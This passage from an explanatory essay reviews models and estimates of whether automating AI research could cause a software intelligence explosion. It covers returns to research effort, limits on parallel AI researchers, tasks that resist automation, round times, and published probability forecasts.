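This result depends on the size of λ and β as well as their ratio. Ho and Whitfill themselves consider a λ of 1.40 unrealistic. The table repeats the calculation with a λ of 0.5 and several values of r. Only the first row is from Chan and colleagues.

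| r | λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Efficiency gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.40 | 76% | 17 months | about 400x |
| 1.9 | 0.5 | 85% | 27 months | 17,000x |
| 1.39 | 0.5 | 91% | 44 months | 15 million x |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 94% | 6 years | 1 trillion x |
| 0.83 | 0.5 | 107% | Never | – |

With the same r but a more plausible λ, the 17 months become nearly four years. Efficiency would also have to rise by seven orders of magnitude along the way, and it might reach a ceiling first. The calculation assumes r stays constant. If r fell steadily from 1.39 to zero at a ceiling six orders of magnitude away, it would drop below 1 after a gain of only about 47x, or about 4,200x if the ceiling were 13 orders away.

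Chan and colleagues also assume that neither compute nor data runs short. If an r of 1.39 is the return to labour and experiment compute together, multiplying it by the exponent of 0.55 in Greenblatt's formula gives a return to labour alone of about 0.76, which is too low for an explosion with a fixed stock of chips. Better algorithms could raise that return again by reducing the compute each experiment needs.

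The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and so assumes that replacing a few thousand people with an AI workforce brings no immediate speed-up. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of human research. That implies 20 million AI researchers, though they allow for a factor of ten in either direction.

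That workforce could effectively be much smaller at first. Eth and Davidson point out in the Forethought paper that early systems might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

### A slowdown could still be fast

Eth and Davidson guess that the extra labour might shorten software's doubling time to a month or two. They then compare what happens next for different values of r, ignoring any duplication of work.

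If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If the first takes 30 days, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100. Efficiency would still rise about 30-fold in ten months, faster than almost any current estimate of progress at the frontier. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and after the same 30-day start the fifth would take less than five days.

They estimate from past progress that r is roughly 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware, because past researchers had ever more compute. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if AI automates the research and nobody deliberately slows it down. Their "decently likely" seems about right, since half of the adjusted range, on a log scale, lies below 1.

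### Can millions of researchers work at once?

Every estimate of r comes from a period when research groups grew severalfold a year at most. An AI workforce could be thousands of times larger than the human one it replaces. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that the usual models can't be right about such a jump. In these models, each extra researcher adds less than the one before, but progress can still become arbitrarily fast with enough researchers.

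Trammell argues that no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in successive rounds. AI research has steps that must happen in order too, since many computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. Researchers also need to avoid duplicating work and to learn from one another's results.

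Trammell calls the tools for dividing up and recombining research "parallelization technology". At any moment, these tools set a limit on how much effort a company can use. There are three cases:

- If the tools improve at least as fast as research inputs grow, the standard conclusion holds.
- If they improve more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
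- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

The law of motion can account for this by having usable effort grow as A^p instead of A. An explosion then requires p × r to be above 1. If r is 1.39, p must exceed 0.72, but nobody has measured p.

Trammell also gives reasons why the limit might be loose. Copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs instantly, so switching from people to machines could greatly increase how many researchers can work together. AI researchers could become more intelligent as well as more numerous. But they would need to be more varied than they are now, because copies of one model share the same biases.

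A company could test how many agents it can usefully run at once by giving larger and larger groups of them the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time. It would reach the limit when extra agents mostly repeated one another's work. Repeating the test as coordination tools improve would show how fast the limit rises.

### Tasks that resist automation

The condition r > 1 applies once AI can do everything. Before then, the tasks left to people limit progress. If AI does a share x of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, research output can rise by a factor of at most

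1 / (1 − x)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With the value of 0.61 that Tadepalli takes from *GATE*, the limit is about 370x when AI does 90% of the tasks and 130,000x when it does 99%. If tasks can't substitute for one another at all, the limits are only 10x and 100x.

A few tasks that are hard to automate still allow a very large speed-up, but they stop it from continuing unless AI keeps taking over more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In the paper's simple simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. That simulation includes AI's effect on the rest of the economy, which pays for more research, so it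 is weak evidence about software progress with a fixed supply of chips.

The main uncertainty is how quickly AI will take over the last research tasks. Chan and colleagues say there is no data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they would slow the rest.

### Cheaper researchers and abler researchers

Setting E equal to kA means that doubling the number of AI researchers has the same effect as doubling their ability. Tadepalli objects that this lets quantity substitute for any level of quality. It implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

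Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research AI does with a unit of compute on the tasks it can do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Cheaper AI without new abilities leaves people as the bottleneck. New abilities without cheaper AI spread the same chips over more tasks. An explosion requires both of these returns to be above 1:

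efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research staff

capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research staff)

Efficiency has grown about 2.5x a year and staff about 2.4x. The ratio of these growth rates on a log scale gives an estimate of 1.07 for the returns to efficiency research, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli compared the growth of METR's time horizon with the lengths of 96 tasks that METR uses to measure it. If research tasks have a similar spread of lengths, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Counting only the horizon growth that comes from software, Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

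Both returns were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only sample from ranges that span the published evidence. The efficiency return was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth.

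Small changes to the assumptions move the efficiency returns across the threshold. If efficiency grew 3x a year instead of 2.5x, the returns would be 1.28. If research inputs included experiment compute and grew 3x a year, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes, the returns would be 0.84.

The model also leaves out two important possibilities. A shortage of compute for experiments could prevent an explosion that the model allows. AI with far better research judgement than any person could also drive an explosion, but the model can't represent this because it treats better judgement only as more efficient labour.

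### The time each round takes

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) defines "generation time" as the delay between a discovery and the better AI researchers it makes possible. The standard equation in effect sets this delay to zero.

If every round of research takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so efficiency can't become infinite by a fixed date. That would require the rounds to shorten towards zero quickly enough for their total length to be finite. If each takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into twice the length of the first. But if the second takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on, their total length has no limit.

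Few people expect infinite progress, so a delay's effect on finite gains matters more. Suppose new methods take three months to reach the AI researchers, about as long as some training runs last. With Chan and colleagues' values, the 370-fold gain that makes progress ten times as fast would then take about 27 months instead of 17. Growth would still accelerate from one round to the next.

Companies might also shorten the rounds by continuing to improve an existing model through post-training, or by using part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. In an example from the Forethought paper, a 30x gain could cut a training run to a third of its length and leave a 10x gain for a more capable model. Nobody knows how short the rounds could get. Ord thinks they probably have a minimum length. If so, progress would accelerate as the rounds shortened, then settle into a fast but steady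 exponential, and finally level off.

Ord's analysis also implies that whether growth becomes explosive depends on returns over the whole path, so an r above 1 today is evidence for an explosion but can't confirm one. Ord recommends that companies report their generation times. He adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

### A philosophical objection

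The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case for doubt in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that a claim of long-lasting, accelerating growth needs unusually strong evidence, and that diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical limits count against it. He also argues that ability tends to grow much more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in programs' ratings.

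The chess example depends on how one measures ability. Ord points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Neither scale measures how much extra research a more capable AI would do, and the explosion condition depends on that amount.

Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to meet. Every estimate of r extrapolates from research by people, and no one has yet observed AI systems doing research without them. The evidence may also come from too narrow a set of abilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at optimising algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and code, but not at most other valuable work. Measured efficiency could then rise rapidly while AI still performed poorly on tasks that no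 program can check.

### Probabilities and dates

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that software improvements alone would be enough to sustain accelerating progress. The figure is about 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These feedback loops can reinforce one another, so the chance that progress accelerates by some route is higher still. New chips take much longer to arrive than new software, however. In another paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden give a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress at today's pace into one year.

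Ord is more sceptical. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of a July interview, he finds an explosion credible but thinks AI improving itself probably won't lead to one. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, give no probability. They think AI's contribution is still below the threshold but probably approaching it.

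| View | Stated forecast | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, on feedback loops | About 50% that software alone sustains acceleration | Whether r is above 1 on fixed chips |
| Davidson and Houlden | 60% that an explosion packs over three years of progress into one | The initial speed-up, r and the distance to the ceiling |
| Erdil and Barnett | An explosion probably fades within a 10x gain | How soon r falls below 1 |
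| Tadepalli | An explosion in 49% of simulations | How fast AI becomes cheaper to run |
| Trammell | Acceleration may be slower or may not last | How fast the limit on parallel work rises |
| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Feedback is not yet self-sustaining | How much research abler models add |

Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for language models falls below 1 when they count OpenAI's staff and compute instead of papers. There is reason to prefer the higher, paper-based estimate if extra researchers can make up for missing compute, and reason to expect progress to slow if they can't.

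Forecasters who disagree about dates mostly disagree about when AI will be able to do all the research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if METR's time horizon keeps growing as it has recently, AI will be able to complete research projects of several months by the middle of 2028. Ord thinks human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away. Ord notes that an AI could have an unlimited time horizon and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from few examples, because METR's tasks don't test for these.

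Eth and Davidson argue that an explosion is more likely if AI takes over the research sooner, because r is less likely to have fallen to 1 by then.
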